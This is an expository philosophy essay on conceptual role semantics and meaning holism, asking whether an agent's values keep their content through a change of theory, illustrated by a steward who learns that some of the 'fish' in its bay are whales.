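# Conceptual Role, Meaning Holism and Whether Values Survive a Change of Theory

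## What a concept's role is and how a value depends on it

Conceptual role semantics is a family of philosophical theories about what gives words and thoughts their meaning. Its defenders hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role in the thinker's perception, inference and decision. The inferential part of that role is called its "inferential role". Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, describes the view as an extension of the idea, which goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein, that the meaning of a word is its use. The newer theories consider how a brain or a computer uses symbols internally, as well as how speakers use words with one another.

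When people change their beliefs, they draw different inferences. If inferences determine meanings, as the view holds, a large change of belief looks like a change of meaning as well, perhaps in a great many concepts at once. Philosophers have mostly worried about what this does to communication, disagreement and psychological explanation, but it matters for values too. Someone who wants to protect the fish has to use the concept *fish* to pick out what they want. If that concept changes its meaning, the want may come to be about something else even though the words stay the same.

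### Some terms, and a bay with a hundred animals

A concept is part of a thought, as a word is part of a sentence. The thought that whales are large contains the concepts *whale* and *large*. The content of a thought is what the thinker thinks in having it. Philosophers call content that can be true or false a proposition, and two people who share no language can believe the same proposition. Reference is the relation between a concept and what it is about. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, so the extension of *whale* is the set of all whales. An agent's ontology is the set of objects, properties and states it uses to model the world.

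Beliefs and desires can share a content. *Conceptual Role Semantics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divides each such state into an attitude (believing, desiring, fearing) and what the person believes, desires or fears. In Block's example from *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, believing that one will win the lottery and desiring that one will win have the same content but different effects, since only the belief leads a person to test-drive a Ferrari. Here, a value is a lasting attitude of the wanting kind, and its content is whatever the agent wants.

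For example, a steward (any agent with beliefs and wants) is in charge of a bay and wants the fish in it protected. The bay holds 100 large animals, and the steward believes that all of them are fish, with gills and cold blood. The steward then learns that 20 of them, the whales, breathe air and are warm-blooded.

This is a theory change, a revision of belief that alters how the steward classifies things and not only a single fact. The steward can no longer assume that every large swimming animal in the bay has gills and cold blood, and must decide what to go on calling a fish. Two successor concepts could replace the old one. Successor A restricts "fish" to the 80 animals with gills. Successor B keeps all 100 and gives up the inference from "fish" to "has gills". The steward's patrols can ignore the whales under A but not under B.

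### Role in perception, inference and decision

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilfrid Sellars was arguably the first philosopher to put inference explicitly at the centre of a theory of meaning. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, finds roots of the approach in Rudolf Carnap's work of the 1930s as well as in Sellars's of the 1950s. Sellars called the step from a perception to a thought a language-entry move, as when the steward sees a fin and thinks "there is a fish". He called the step from a thought to an action a language-departure move, as when the steward concludes that the fish are in trouble and sends out a boat. Between these moves come inferences from one thought to another, such as from "that is a fish" to "that has gills", or from "the water is losing oxygen" to "the fish will die".

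Gilbert Harman included perception and action in the theory from the start. His paper "(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics" (reproduced in part in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*) counts as a concept's role anything special it does in perception, in inference, and in the practical reasoning that leads to action. Concepts differ in how much they depend on each of these. Colour concepts depend heavily on perception but also on inference, since anyone who thinks that a thing is red at some place and time can infer that it is not also green there. Number concepts depend more on inference. In a passage that Block (1986) quotes in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Harman adds the concept of danger, which is the concept it is partly because of how thoughts that contain it affect what people do. This example is relevant to values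 because it ties having a concept to acting on it. If a creature sorted dangerous things from safe ones perfectly but never acted any differently towards them, it would be rather doubtful that it had the concept of danger.

Harman also thinks that concepts have roles and that whole beliefs and desires mostly don't. Most possible beliefs are never held by anyone. His example is the possible belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola, which has a clear content but no regular use in anyone's thinking. Its content must therefore come from the concepts in it, which do have regular uses. The same goes for wants. The steward can form a want it has never had before, and the want has a content at once because the steward already uses the concepts in it elsewhere.

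Ned Block's version is more mechanical. Suppose a thinker has an internal symbol between the sentences "Felix is a cat" and "Felix is an animal". The symbol means "if ... then", whatever its shape, if it has the following pattern of causes and effects. Given that Felix is a cat, the thinker tends to record that Felix is an animal. Given that Felix is not an animal, the thinker tends to record that Felix is not a cat. Asked whether Felix is an animal, the thinker tends to search for "Felix is a cat".

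Many of a symbol's causes and effects have nothing to do with its meaning, and Block uses an analogy to explain how he excludes them. The culinary role of herring includes only their causal relations to human dining, and not, for example, the fact that they occasionally amuse penguins. Conceptual role likewise includes only the causal relations that bear on inference and decision, and not, for example, the effect that happy thoughts might have on a person's immune system. Block's 1998 entry makes explicit that it also includes counterfactual relations, such as what a thought would have led to if the stimuli or the thinker's other states had been different. Block and Harman disagree about whether conceptual role extends to objects in the world or includes only what is inside the thinker's body, with reference as a second factor of meaning, but the steward's difficulty arises either way.

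One reason to believe this comes from how people learn scientific terms. Students of Newtonian mechanics learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because the terms can't be defined in words the students already know. Block adds that a modern chemist who wants to understand the theory of phlogiston (the substance that burning things supposedly gave off) has to learn some eighteenth-century ways of reasoning, since no modern term has the role that "principle" had for the phlogiston theorists.

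The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two further arguments. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature without grasping the concept of temperature, which suggests that grasping a concept requires inferential connections as well as a reliable response. Someone can also accept that table salt dissolves while doubting that sodium chloride does, even though the two terms refer to the same substance, so their significance seems to involve more than reference.

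None of this settles when two roles count as the same, which Block calls the crucial question for the view and does not claim to answer. Some differences plainly don't matter. If one person takes longer than another to get from a premise to a conclusion, we need not suppose that they mean different things. Other differences are harder to judge. If one person infers "dangerous" from "tiger" and another does not, do they have the same concept? What if they differ over inferring "animal" from "tiger"? Is the second difference different in kind from the first, or only bigger? The steward's question about gills is another hard case, and it is not obvious which of the two inferences about tigers it resembles.

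### Field's version: role as conditional probability

When Block wrote in 1986 he knew of one precise statement of a theory of this sort, which Hartry Field had published in 1977. Field works with degrees of belief, numbers from 0 to 1 that stand for how confident a thinker is. Write P(A | C) for the thinker's confidence in the sentence A on the supposition that C. Then, as Block reports the definition, two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a thinker if and only if

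P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C.

In the steward's case, someone will draw one of the 100 animals at random. Let F be "the animal is a fish" and G be "the animal has gills". If the steward adopts successor A after learning about the whales, it gives F and G each a probability of 0.8, and these probabilities stay equal whatever else it supposes, so F and G have the same role. Under successor B, their roles differ. F has probability 1 and G still has 0.8, and on the supposition that the animal breathes air, F stays at 1 while G drops to 0.

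Before the discovery, the steward was certain of both F and G, so both had probability 1 on any supposition that it gave some chance of being true. The same was true of every other sentence of which it was certain, including "two and two make four". If C may range only over sentences with a probability above zero, the definition therefore makes all certainties synonymous. More generally, A and B have the same role exactly when the thinker is sure that they are either both true or both false. (If they have the same role, then P(B | A) must equal P(A | A), which is 1, and likewise P(A | B) must be 1, so the thinker gives no probability to the cases where A and B differ. Conversely, if the thinker gives those cases no probability, they still have none after supposing C, so A and B are equally probable given C.) This is a poor account of meaning, because people can be sure that two statements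 are either both true or both false without taking them to mean the same.

The repair is to let C range over suppositions that the thinker has ruled out. We can then ask what the old steward would have thought about F on the supposition that the animal breathes air. If it would have thought "then it's no fish", the old role already fitted successor A better. If it would have thought "what a peculiar fish", the old role fitted B better. But the steward may have had no settled disposition, since an agent that has never considered an air-breathing animal in the bay need not have any view about what to call one. In that case the old role, however completely described, does not determine a successor.

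Block reports Harman's objection to Field that people who reason by adjusting probabilities never change their minds, only their degrees of belief. Block is reasonably unpersuaded, since on such a theory a change of mind is just a change in degree of belief. His own, better objection is that updating on evidence moves probability among hypotheses the thinker already has, and the theory doesn't explain where new hypotheses come from, particularly those that involve new ideas. Theory change introduces many such hypotheses. If the old steward had no concept of a warm-blooded sea animal, it had assigned no probability to hypotheses about one.

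Harman calculated that a reasoner with thirty propositions as evidence would need to keep track of about a billion conditional probabilities (two to the thirtieth power). No actual thinker does this, so Field's roles would have to be idealised. Block knew of no discussion of whether roles should be based on ideal or actual reasoning. Idealising takes roles further from what is in anyone's head, but if they are based on actual practice, well-known fallacies such as the gambler's fallacy may become part of what people's words mean.

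Block's definition has a single thinker's probabilities on both sides of the equation, so it doesn't directly compare two thinkers. To compare one person's "fish" with another's, one would have to run through every C in both heads, after first deciding which of the second person's sentences corresponds to each C of the first's. That looks very much like deciding what the sentences mean. Block notes a similar limit in discussing cats and dogs, and cites a 1978 paper by Field. One might try to tell "cat" from "dog" by the words themselves, since "is a cat" excludes "is a dog", but that would at best give sameness of meaning within one person, not between people. The steward before the discovery and the steward after it are like two people in this respect. Spelling is the only way to pair up their sentences without first deciding what they mean, and the same spelling doesn't show that two sentences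 have the same meaning.

### Atomism, molecularism and holism

Theorists disagree about how many of a concept's connections to other concepts and beliefs are part of its meaning. Atomists hold that none are. Fodor, the best-known recent atomist, even insisted that a mind could have exactly one belief. Molecularists hold that a few connections, the concept's core, are part of its meaning. In Block's example, "chase" might mean *try to catch*, a small piece of theory that people with very different beliefs can share. Holists hold that all the connections matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) defines meaning holism as the view that the meanings of terms depend on one another, so that a change in any one changes all the rest.

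| View | What fixes the meaning of "fish" | What the news about the whales does to that meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Atomism | A relation to fish themselves, for instance a causal one | Nothing, so long as the relation holds |
| Molecularism | A core of inferences | Changes it if "has gills" is in the core, otherwise leaves it alone |
| Holism | Every inference that "fish" enters into | Changes it, along with the meaning of every connected concept |

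Conceptual role semantics does not by itself commit anyone to holism. Block is clear that its defenders can hold that only part of a concept's role fixes its meaning. But they then have to say which part, and if they cannot, they tend to end up as holists.

### Three things people call a change of values

The steward may well act differently after the discovery. Suppose somebody asks for permission to run a shipping lane through water where only the whales feed. The steward would have refused before the discovery, but if it has since adopted successor A, it agrees. Whether its values have changed depends on what "values have changed" means, and people use that phrase for at least three different things.

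The first possibility is a new desire. The steward might have stopped caring about the animals and started caring about the port's revenue. This change need not involve the meaning of "fish", and the steward would agree to the lane even if all 100 animals had gills.

A new belief about means is a different case. Suppose the steward permits a shipping lane because it has learned that shipping noise drives off illegal trawlers, and that the animals do better with a lane than without one. It still wants what it always wanted, and the lane is a new way to get it. An observer who sees only the permit might wrongly suspect that the steward has betrayed its values.

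A value's content can also change. The steward still wants the fish protected, just as strongly and, as far as it can tell, in the same sense, but what would count as protecting them has changed because the meaning of "fish" has changed. This is value drift in the sense used below, a change in what a value is about that comes from a change in the meaning of its concepts. It is the hardest of the three changes for the steward to notice in itself, because the sentence it would use to report its value is the same before and after.

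A steward that has adopted successor A can, however, plausibly deny that its values have drifted: "I always wanted the fish protected. I used to believe that the whales were fish, and I was mistaken." If "fish" meant *animal with gills* all along, this is right. The steward has only corrected a false belief about 20 animals, and successor B would change what the value is about. If "fish" meant something more like *the big swimming creatures of this bay*, the defence fails, because the old value covered the whales and A leaves out a fifth of the animals the steward was there to protect. Whether there has been drift therefore depends on what the old concept meant. Nobody can determine that from the steward's behaviour before the discovery, because the two readings picked out the same 100 animals as far as the steward knew.

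### The drift argument

Holism appears to make the question moot by giving the same answer every time. The argument has four premises.

1. A value's content depends on the meaning of its concepts.
2. A concept's meaning is its whole role.
3. Theory change alters the role of every connected concept.
4. Any change of role is a change of meaning.

So a change of theory alters every value that depends on connected concepts. If that is right, neither A nor B nor any other successor would preserve what the steward wanted.

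Premise 1 looks like the safe one, and Harman's point about Coca-Cola, that the content of an attitude comes from the concepts in it, supports it. But the argument needs something stronger than "depends on". Its conclusion follows only if every change in what a concept means changes what the agent wants. Someone who moves from wanting table salt on the table to wanting sodium chloride there has in some sense exchanged one concept for another, but the same shaker would satisfy both wants.

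There is a short argument for premise 2, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most direct arguments for holism rely on it. The first step is that some of an expression's inferential properties are part of its meaning. The second is that if some are, then all are. It follows that all are. Atomists deny the first step and molecularists deny the second. The second step is supported by W. V. Quine's attack on the notion of analytic statements, which are correct by virtue of meaning alone.

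The Encyclopedia defends premise 3, which can seem exaggerated, by arguing that chains of inference run everywhere: "squirrel" connects to "animal", "animal" to "koala", and "koala" to "Australia". News about whales could therefore affect the concept *lighthouse*. Field's formula shows this more sharply if we use it to compare a sentence's conditional probabilities before and after a discovery, which goes beyond the use that Block reports. Let L be "the lighthouse is lit", and suppose that the steward gives it a probability of 0.5 throughout, independently of anything to do with animals. Let G be "the biggest whale has gills", and let C be "L or G". Before the discovery, the steward was certain of G, so supposing C taught it nothing, and P(L | C) was 0.5. Afterwards, it is certain that G is false, so supposing C forces L to be true, and this fact about a whale has doubled P(L | C) to 1.

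The definition covers every C, including "L or G". Perhaps such a silly sentence should be excluded, but anyone who excludes it is choosing among the parts of a role, as molecularists do.

Another way to resist premise 3 is to change what a role consists of. Some theorists, including Robert Brandom, build roles out of the inferences a thinker ought to draw rather than the ones it does draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of gold. A person may change their mind about gold's atomic number, and so change the inferences they make, while the inferences they should make stay the same. On this view, the steward's discovery brings its practice closer to a role the concept already had. Someone who holds this view must still say whether the old steward ought to have inferred "has gills" from "fish", and the two successors still give different answers to that question.

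If a concept's meaning simply is its whole role, premise 4 repeats premise 2, because a different role is then a different meaning. But many people who accept something like premise 2 mean only that the whole role *determines* the meaning, and then premise 4 is a substantial further claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this with a function that takes each total role to a meaning. Holism about meaning follows only if the function is one-to-one, so that different roles always yield different meanings. It might instead be many-to-one, like the function from examination marks to grades. Every mark bears on the grade, yet a student can gain two marks and keep the same grade. In that case the steward's "fish" could keep its meaning through considerable change in its role. The Encyclopedia adds that nobody is likely to establish the one-to-one claim without a substantial account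 of how use determines meaning, and rejecting atomism and molecularism does not supply one.

The tests for whether a value has survived differ in how they treat these premises. Anyone who demands an identical role accepts all four, and the objections to holism in Fodor and Ernest Lepore's 1992 book are in effect objections to holding 2 and 4 together. Molecularists reject 2 and look for a core that the theory change has left intact. Those who prefer to measure similarity keep 2 and weaken 4, so that a small change of role makes a small change of meaning, which an agent might be able to accept. Those who check for sameness of reference either reject 2, as atomists do, or use the vagueness of premise 1 to say that a want is about the things its concepts refer to, whatever happens to their roles. Premise 3 is doubtful for evaluative concepts such as "good" and "ought", because it is far from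 clear that learning about whales changes the role of "ought" in anyone's deliberation. The formal methods for carrying preferences into a new ontology avoid premise 1 by attaching preferences to the states of a model instead of the meanings of words, but they then need a rule for matching the old states with the new.

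## Testing for an identical role: the holism objection

The strictest test of whether a value has survived a change of theory requires its concepts to keep exactly the same role. By this test, the steward still wants the same thing only if it would draw all the same inferences to and from "fish" as before, apply "fish" on the same occasions, and let the concept guide its actions in the same way. Any difference in role makes "fish" a different concept, so a wish that contains it becomes a wish for something else.

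Few people would adopt such a test without an argument for it. If that argument is sound, any more lenient test measures something other than sameness of meaning.

### From some inferences to all of them

The short argument behind premise 2 is that some of a concept's inferences fix its meaning, and if some do, all do, so all of them do. Fodor and Lepore set out this argument to attack it in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, but they are fair about why people accept each step.

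The first step rests on cases in which two terms refer to the same thing but differ in significance, such as "table salt" and "sodium chloride". Fodor and Lepore trace the point to Gottlob Frege and use the example of "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", which both refer to Venus. On this view, the two names differ in the inferences that go with them, since people who understand "the Morning Star" are ready to infer that it rises in the morning.

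The second step relies on Quine. Anyone who holds that only *some* inferences determine a word's meaning has to say what distinguishes them, and the traditional answer is that they are analytic. The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" is analytic, and the inference from "bachelor" to "eats standing up" is not, however often it holds. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), Quine argued that nobody had managed to explain this difference, in part because the explanations are circular. "Bachelors are unmarried" is said to be analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. They are said to be synonyms because one can replace the other without changing the truth of what we say, even about what is necessarily so. But explaining this kind of necessity requires the notion of analyticity again.

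The other part concerns evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces meaning holism to Quine's remark that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". Observations bear on bodies of belief, and seldom on one statement alone. Suppose the steward sees one of its large animals come up and breathe. It could restore consistency by giving up the belief that all fish have gills, the belief that this animal is a fish, or the belief that the animal was breathing. If "fish have gills" were true by meaning alone, the steward could not take the first option, but it can. On Quine's view, no further fact about the steward makes one of these revisions a change of meaning and the others only changes of belief.

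This doesn't prove that all inferences count. Fodor and Lepore themselves complain that it is a slippery slope to go from "there is no principled difference between the inferences that fix meaning and those that don't" to "either all of them do or none do". Similarly, there is no principled height at which a hill becomes a mountain, but it doesn't follow that every hill is a mountain.

It is also unclear which claim Quine is supposed to have established. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, finds three behind the slogan that there is no analytic/synthetic distinction. The first is that no statement is true by virtue of meaning alone. The second is that if there are such truths, we can't know them a priori, that is, without evidence from experience. The third is that there are no inferences that people must accept in order to mean what they do by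 their words. Only the third directly concerns which inferences fix meaning. But if it is true, no inferences fix meaning, which contradicts both the first step of the argument and the holist's conclusion that they all do. The holist needs a subtler claim, that some inferences fix meaning although no fact separates them from the rest. That may be right, but it is much harder to derive from Quine than people tend to assume.

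Defenders of a core think that the line can be drawn after all. Suppose for now that they are wrong and the argument works.

### A biscuit in the shape of a fish

Before the steward hears about the whales, it might learn that the harbour café has started selling biscuits shaped like fish. It can then infer from "that is a fish" that the café sells something of roughly that shape, which it could not do before. The inference is trivial, but it is new, so the role of "fish" has changed and the steward's value fails the test.

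The value is unchanged in every way that the steward or anyone else could care about. The steward is thinking of the same 100 animals, sends out the same patrols and would refuse the same shipping lanes. A holist can't reply that the biscuits have nothing to do with what "fish" means, because that would require sorting a concept's inferences into those that fix its meaning and those that don't.

The change in meaning also spreads, for the same reason that news about whales affected *lighthouse*. If "fish" has changed its meaning, then so has "net", because the steward infers from one to the other, and so has everything the steward connects with nets. By this test, the steward has lost all its values at once because of a biscuit.

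### What the objection does to values

Fodor and Lepore argue that if meaning holism were true, no one could ever change their mind, no two people could share a belief, and nobody could contradict anybody else. Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, calls this complaint "the Old Hat" to distinguish it from their newer argument about cows. Each of these consequences for belief has a counterpart for values, and some of the counterparts are odder.

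In Block's example, to change my mind about whether toads cause warts, I must first accept and later deny the same claim. On the holist's view I can't, because accepting it was part of what I meant by "toad". Now suppose the steward stops caring about fish. On this view, its present concepts don't express what it used to want, so we can't say, as we would like to, that it reconsidered that very thing and no longer wants it. The steward can lose its old value, but it can't reject the value, regret having had it, or decide to take it up again.

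The strict test also removes the difference between the three things people call a change of values. When the steward learned that shipping noise drives off trawlers, it seemed to gain a belief about means and keep its end. On the strict test, the new belief changes the role of "fish" and so changes the end. New desires have the same effect, because a concept's role includes its part in decisions. Every case of the first two kinds is then also a case of the third, and the term "value drift" no longer marks a distinction.

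Requiring an identical role also rules out disagreement. Suppose one steward wants the lane closed for the sake of the fish and another, equally devoted to fish, wants it open. They seem to share a goal and disagree about how to reach it, but under this requirement, if they differ in any belief about fish, they have different goals and no dispute. Block points out that they couldn't agree either, since agreement and disagreement both require a common content. The same problem arises when one person hands a value over to another. If the owner of the bay says "protect the fish" and the steward sincerely undertakes to do so, the steward has undertaken what the owner asked for only if the two share every belief they have.

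Psychological laws need contents that many people share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that thirsty people who believe there is a glass of water in front of them will, all else being equal, try to drink from it. A similar law for values would be that people who want the fish protected, and believe that trawling kills them, will tend to oppose trawling. If holism is true, this law covers only one person at one time. Some laws do survive, such as the generalisation in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Meaning Holism* that someone who wants X more than Y, and has a choice between them, will choose X. This can hold for everybody even if no two people mean the same thing by the words that replace X. So a holist could keep the purely formal part of the theory of choice, but would have to give up any generalisation about what people who want fish protected tend to do.

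The Encyclopedia also raises a problem about reasoning to new conclusions. Under holism, if I infer something I didn't believe before, the words in my conclusion differ in meaning from the same words in my premises, so the inference isn't valid. Practical reasoning has the same problem. The steward wants the fish protected, works out for the first time that a net across the channel would protect them, and sets the net. By the time it reaches that conclusion, it no longer has the end it was reasoning from. Merely thinking about how to get what it wants would have to count as drift.

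### Does the test prove too much?

The holism objection defeats the test for an identical role, at least for judging values. Every agent that learns anything fails the test, whether or not its values have survived in whatever sense matters to it. The probability of failing is 1 in either case, so by Bayes' theorem a failure should not change our confidence that the values have survived.

The test is worse than uninformative as a guide to action. A steward that wanted to keep its present value, and believed that only an identical role would preserve it, would have a reason to avoid all news. It would refuse to hear about the biscuits, but also that the water was losing oxygen, and the fish would die even though its concept of them had not changed.

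None of this shows that the argument for the test is unsound. Fodor and Lepore allow that a convinced holist might accept the consequences. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, replies that holism has these problems in principle but can avoid them in practice, and that its implications may even be desirable. Many holists would add that the biscuits change the meaning of "fish" only very slightly. That may be true, but then the size of the change is what matters, and we need a way to measure it. Even if people never strictly keep "the same value" while their beliefs are changing, we still have to distinguish the steward who has heard about the biscuits from the steward who has stopped counting whales as fish, and the identical-role test can't do that.

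### Brown cows

Because a determined holist can put up with the Old Hat, Fodor and Lepore wanted an objection that no one who studies language could dismiss, and they base it on compositionality. A language is compositional if, idioms aside, the meaning of a complex expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. They regard compositionality as non-negotiable because it explains how people can understand sentences they have never met, and why a language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can also express the thought that Mary loves John. Values depend on compositionality too, because it gives content to wishes the steward has never had before, such as a wish that the injured fish be moved to the north of the bay.

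Meanings compose, but Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles don't. Someone who thinks that brown cows are dangerous will infer "dangerous" from "brown cow". That inference is part of the role of "brown cow", but it comes from the person's beliefs about brown cows and doesn't seem to come from the role of "brown" or "cow".

They make the same point against Field's roles, which consist of conditional probabilities. For example, a farmer might believe that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that ten things are both, and that nine of these ten brown cows are dangerous and nothing else is. For this farmer, the probability that something is dangerous is 0.9% (9 in 1,000) if it is a cow, also 0.9% if it is brown, but 90% if it is a brown cow.

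The third figure could still be a function of the other two, since, as Block remarks, a function can take two low numbers to a high one. To rule this out, we need a case where the same two numbers go with different results. That requires a second farmer who agrees with the first about how many things there are of each kind but disagrees about which are dangerous.

| | First farmer | Second farmer |
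|---|---|---|
| Brown cows | 10 | 10 |
| Dangerous brown cows | 9 | 0 |
| Other dangerous cows | 0 | 9 |
| Other dangerous brown things | 0 | 9 |
| Risk from a cow | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Risk from a brown thing | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Risk from a brown cow | 90% | 0% |

The farmers agree about the risk from cows and the risk from brown things but disagree completely about brown cows, so the first two risks don't determine the third.

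A defender of inferential roles would say that only analytic inferences belong to meaning. The inference from "brown cow" to "brown animal" is analytic, and it comes from the parts, because "cow" implies "animal". The inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" isn't analytic, so it can be left out. Fodor and Lepore agree that this would restore compositionality, but it needs the analytic/synthetic distinction, which Quine is supposed to have destroyed. They conclude that nobody can hold all three of these claims: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that there is no principled analytic/synthetic distinction.

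They think compositionality by itself supplies only a small part of the missing distinction. If "brown cow" gets its meaning from "brown" and "cow", then the structure of the phrase guarantees the inference from "brown cow" to "brown". But structure can't separate the inference to "animal" from the inference to "dangerous", since neither word occurs in "brown cow". To keep "dangerous" out, one has to deny that being *the kind of thing whose brown members are dangerous* is part of what "cow" means, and that requires an analytic/synthetic distinction for single words.

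If Fodor and Lepore are right, the argument for the identical-role test fails whether or not there is a principled analytic/synthetic distinction. If there is one, we can count only *some* inferences as fixing meaning, and if there isn't, inferences don't fix meaning at all. The argument for holism combines the claim that inferential roles fix meaning with Quine's rejection of the distinction, and on their view the two are incompatible.

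### How roles might compose after all

Block replies that inferential roles do compose if we put enough into them. He uses rattling snakes where Fodor and Lepore use brown cows. If the role of "snake" includes the inference from "snake" to "dangerous if rattling", then the inference from "rattling snake" to "dangerous" does follow from the roles of "rattling" and "snake". A holist can hardly object to including this inference, because holists include every inference in a word's role.

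The reply also works for the two farmers. On Field's theory, the role of "this cow is dangerous" includes the sentence's probability on every supposition, not just the single figure of 0.9%. On the supposition "this is brown", the first farmer gives it a probability of 90% and the second gives it 0%. So the farmers' roles for "cow" were different from the start, and someone who knew either whole role could read off the risk from brown cows.

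In Block's general recipe, the semantic value of a sentence is a pair of sets, the inferences that lead to it and the inferences that lead away from it. The semantic value of a word is the collection of these pairs for all the sentences that contain the word. To find the value of "water floats ships", we look in the value of "water" for the pair that belongs to that sentence. This lookup is a function from the value of a part to the value of the whole, which is all that the definition requires. Block calls the result hyper-compositionality.

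Block's recipe may look like cheating, because compositionality was supposed to explain how people understand new sentences, and here the meaning of each word already includes all the sentences it will ever occur in. Block accepts that his recipe doesn't explain this, and adds that other respectable theories of meaning, such as those that use possible worlds, don't either. He thinks the existence of a function from parts to wholes is a matter for semantics, and he leaves the way people store and combine meanings in their heads to psychology. That seems a fair answer to a charge of inconsistency. It helps less with the steward's new wish about injured fish, which was supposed to get its content from concepts the steward already had. On Block's recipe, those concepts contain the wish only because they already contain every thought they will ever occur in.

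McCullagh's *Do inferential roles compose?* offers a more modest version. It builds a restricted inference into "brown", so that one may infer "dangerous" from "brown" only when "brown" occurs together with "is a cow". We would need only finitely many such clauses, because a brain stores only finitely many beliefs and the rest follow by inference. If the language contains "if" and "and", we don't need these clauses at all, since the speaker can believe that whatever is brown and a cow is dangerous, and the inference follows from that belief and the roles of "if" and "and".

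McCullagh notices that the clause could just as well have gone under "cow". This choice affects the identical-role test, though he finds it harmless because both versions license the same inferences. Suppose the steward learns that spotted fish are poisonous. If we enter this under "spotted", the role of "fish" is unchanged and the value survives, but if we enter it under "fish", the value fails. Nothing about the steward determines which entry is right. A full-blown holist can avoid the choice by entering the belief under both words, but then faces the problem with the biscuits again.

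Fodor and Lepore answer Block in their 1992 book. They argue that if "dangerous if rattling" is part of the meaning of "snake", then "rattling snakes are dangerous" is analytic, which they call "perfectly mad". Block replies that they accept that "brown cows are brown" is analytic, so they can't say that analyticity is a mere confusion. He adds that if they say danger isn't part of what "rattling snake" means, they have assumed that holism is false, which is what they were trying to prove. Without this assumption, he thinks, the new argument is little more than the Old Hat.

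Their answer also needs the principle that any inference that helps give a word its meaning must be analytic. Block denies this for *narrow* meaning, the kind that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Two people can be exactly alike inside and say the same words, one truly and the other falsely, because their surroundings differ. Narrow meanings are therefore neither true nor false in themselves, so they can't be true by virtue of meaning. Boghossian thinks this is beside the point, since one could ask the same question about whatever virtue narrow meanings have in place of truth. His own objection is that if nobody counts as meaning *dog* by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "animal" from it, people must *treat* the inference as valid, but it need not *be* valid.

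A steward that adopted successor A could say in its defence that its values hadn't drifted, because it had only corrected a mistake. But if Boghossian is right, the mistake may have been part of what defined the old concept. Suppose that having the old concept required being ready to infer "fish" from "big swimming creature of this bay". That inference could fail for the whales and still be essential to the concept. A steward that gave it up would be correcting an error and also changing its concept, so its values could have drifted even if it was right that it had been mistaken.

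Boghossian also thinks that Fodor and Lepore can't use Quine as they do. Anyone who believes that words have definite meanings must allow that two words could have the same one, and then the statement that connects them is true by virtue of meaning. Fodor and Lepore say as much about B. F. Skinner's theory, on which a speaker trained to say both "dog" and "shmog" in the presence of dogs would mean the same by both. "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would then be analytic. If Quine had shown that there are no such truths, he would have ruled out every theory of meaning, including the one that Fodor and Lepore prefer. They could retreat to the claim that there are no inferences a speaker must accept in order to mean what they do. But that contradicts conceptual role semantics directly, which makes their example about cows unnecessary. Boghossian concludes that the only plausible version of conceptual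 role semantics lets some inferences fix meaning and not others.

Brandom gives up compositionality and argues that we can do without it. According to the Encyclopedia, he holds that meanings can be recursive without being compositional. Sentences come in levels of complexity, and the meanings at each level determine the meanings at the next. But to work out the meaning of a compound sentence, one may have to look at many or even all of the simpler sentences, including ones that aren't parts of it. A finite mind could learn such a language in principle. The Encyclopedia allows that a compositional language might be easier to learn, but Fodor and Lepore need the stronger claim that our language has to be compositional.

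If Brandom is right, checking values one concept at a time is not enough. The content of the wish that the injured fish be moved north could change even if "injured", "fish" and "north" kept their meanings, because some simpler sentence elsewhere had changed. To confirm that a complex value has survived, one would have to check every simpler sentence.

The identical-role test doesn't depend much on who wins the dispute about cows. If Fodor and Lepore are right, the test loses its supporting argument. If Block is right, holism is consistent, but the test still implies that the steward's values do not survive in the biscuit example. To judge changes of mind, Block himself would count contents as the same when they have the same truth conditions, rather than the same narrow role, much as we can classify bathtubs by price when their shape doesn't matter. This is in effect a test of reference.

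### Many roles, one meaning

Almost everyone on both sides has assumed premise 4, that any change of role is a change of meaning. In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Jackman (1999) uses the comparison with examination grades to argue that holism doesn't require this premise. He calls holists moderate if they let many roles yield one meaning, and radical if they think each new role brings a new meaning.

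Jackman's later paper, *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, uses the same idea against the argument from compositionality. The cow example counts only against the claim that a term's meaning literally is its role, not against the weaker claim that its role determines its meaning. Jackman credits T. A. Warfield (1993) with the charge that Fodor and Lepore had conflated the two claims. He also credits Pagin (1997), in *Is Compositionality Compatible with Holism*, with having already used the distinction to reconcile compositionality with holism.

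Suppose the meaning of "cow" is the set of cows and the meaning of "brown" is the set of brown things. The meaning of "brown cow" is then the set of things that belong to both, which is ten animals for each farmer. These meanings compose regardless of what the farmers believe about danger. Their beliefs can still help explain why "cow" stands for that set and no other. Jackman uses Robert Stalnaker's terms for this distinction. *Descriptive* semantics is about which meanings words have, and *foundational* semantics is about why they have them. One can be an atomist about the first and a holist about the second, which is how Jackman reads Donald Davidson.

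The claim that many roles yield one meaning allows meanings to be stable but doesn't by itself explain why they are. It would be true even if only two roles in the whole world shared a meaning, which would not reassure the steward. To learn whether "fish" kept its meaning through a particular change, we need to know the function from roles to meanings.

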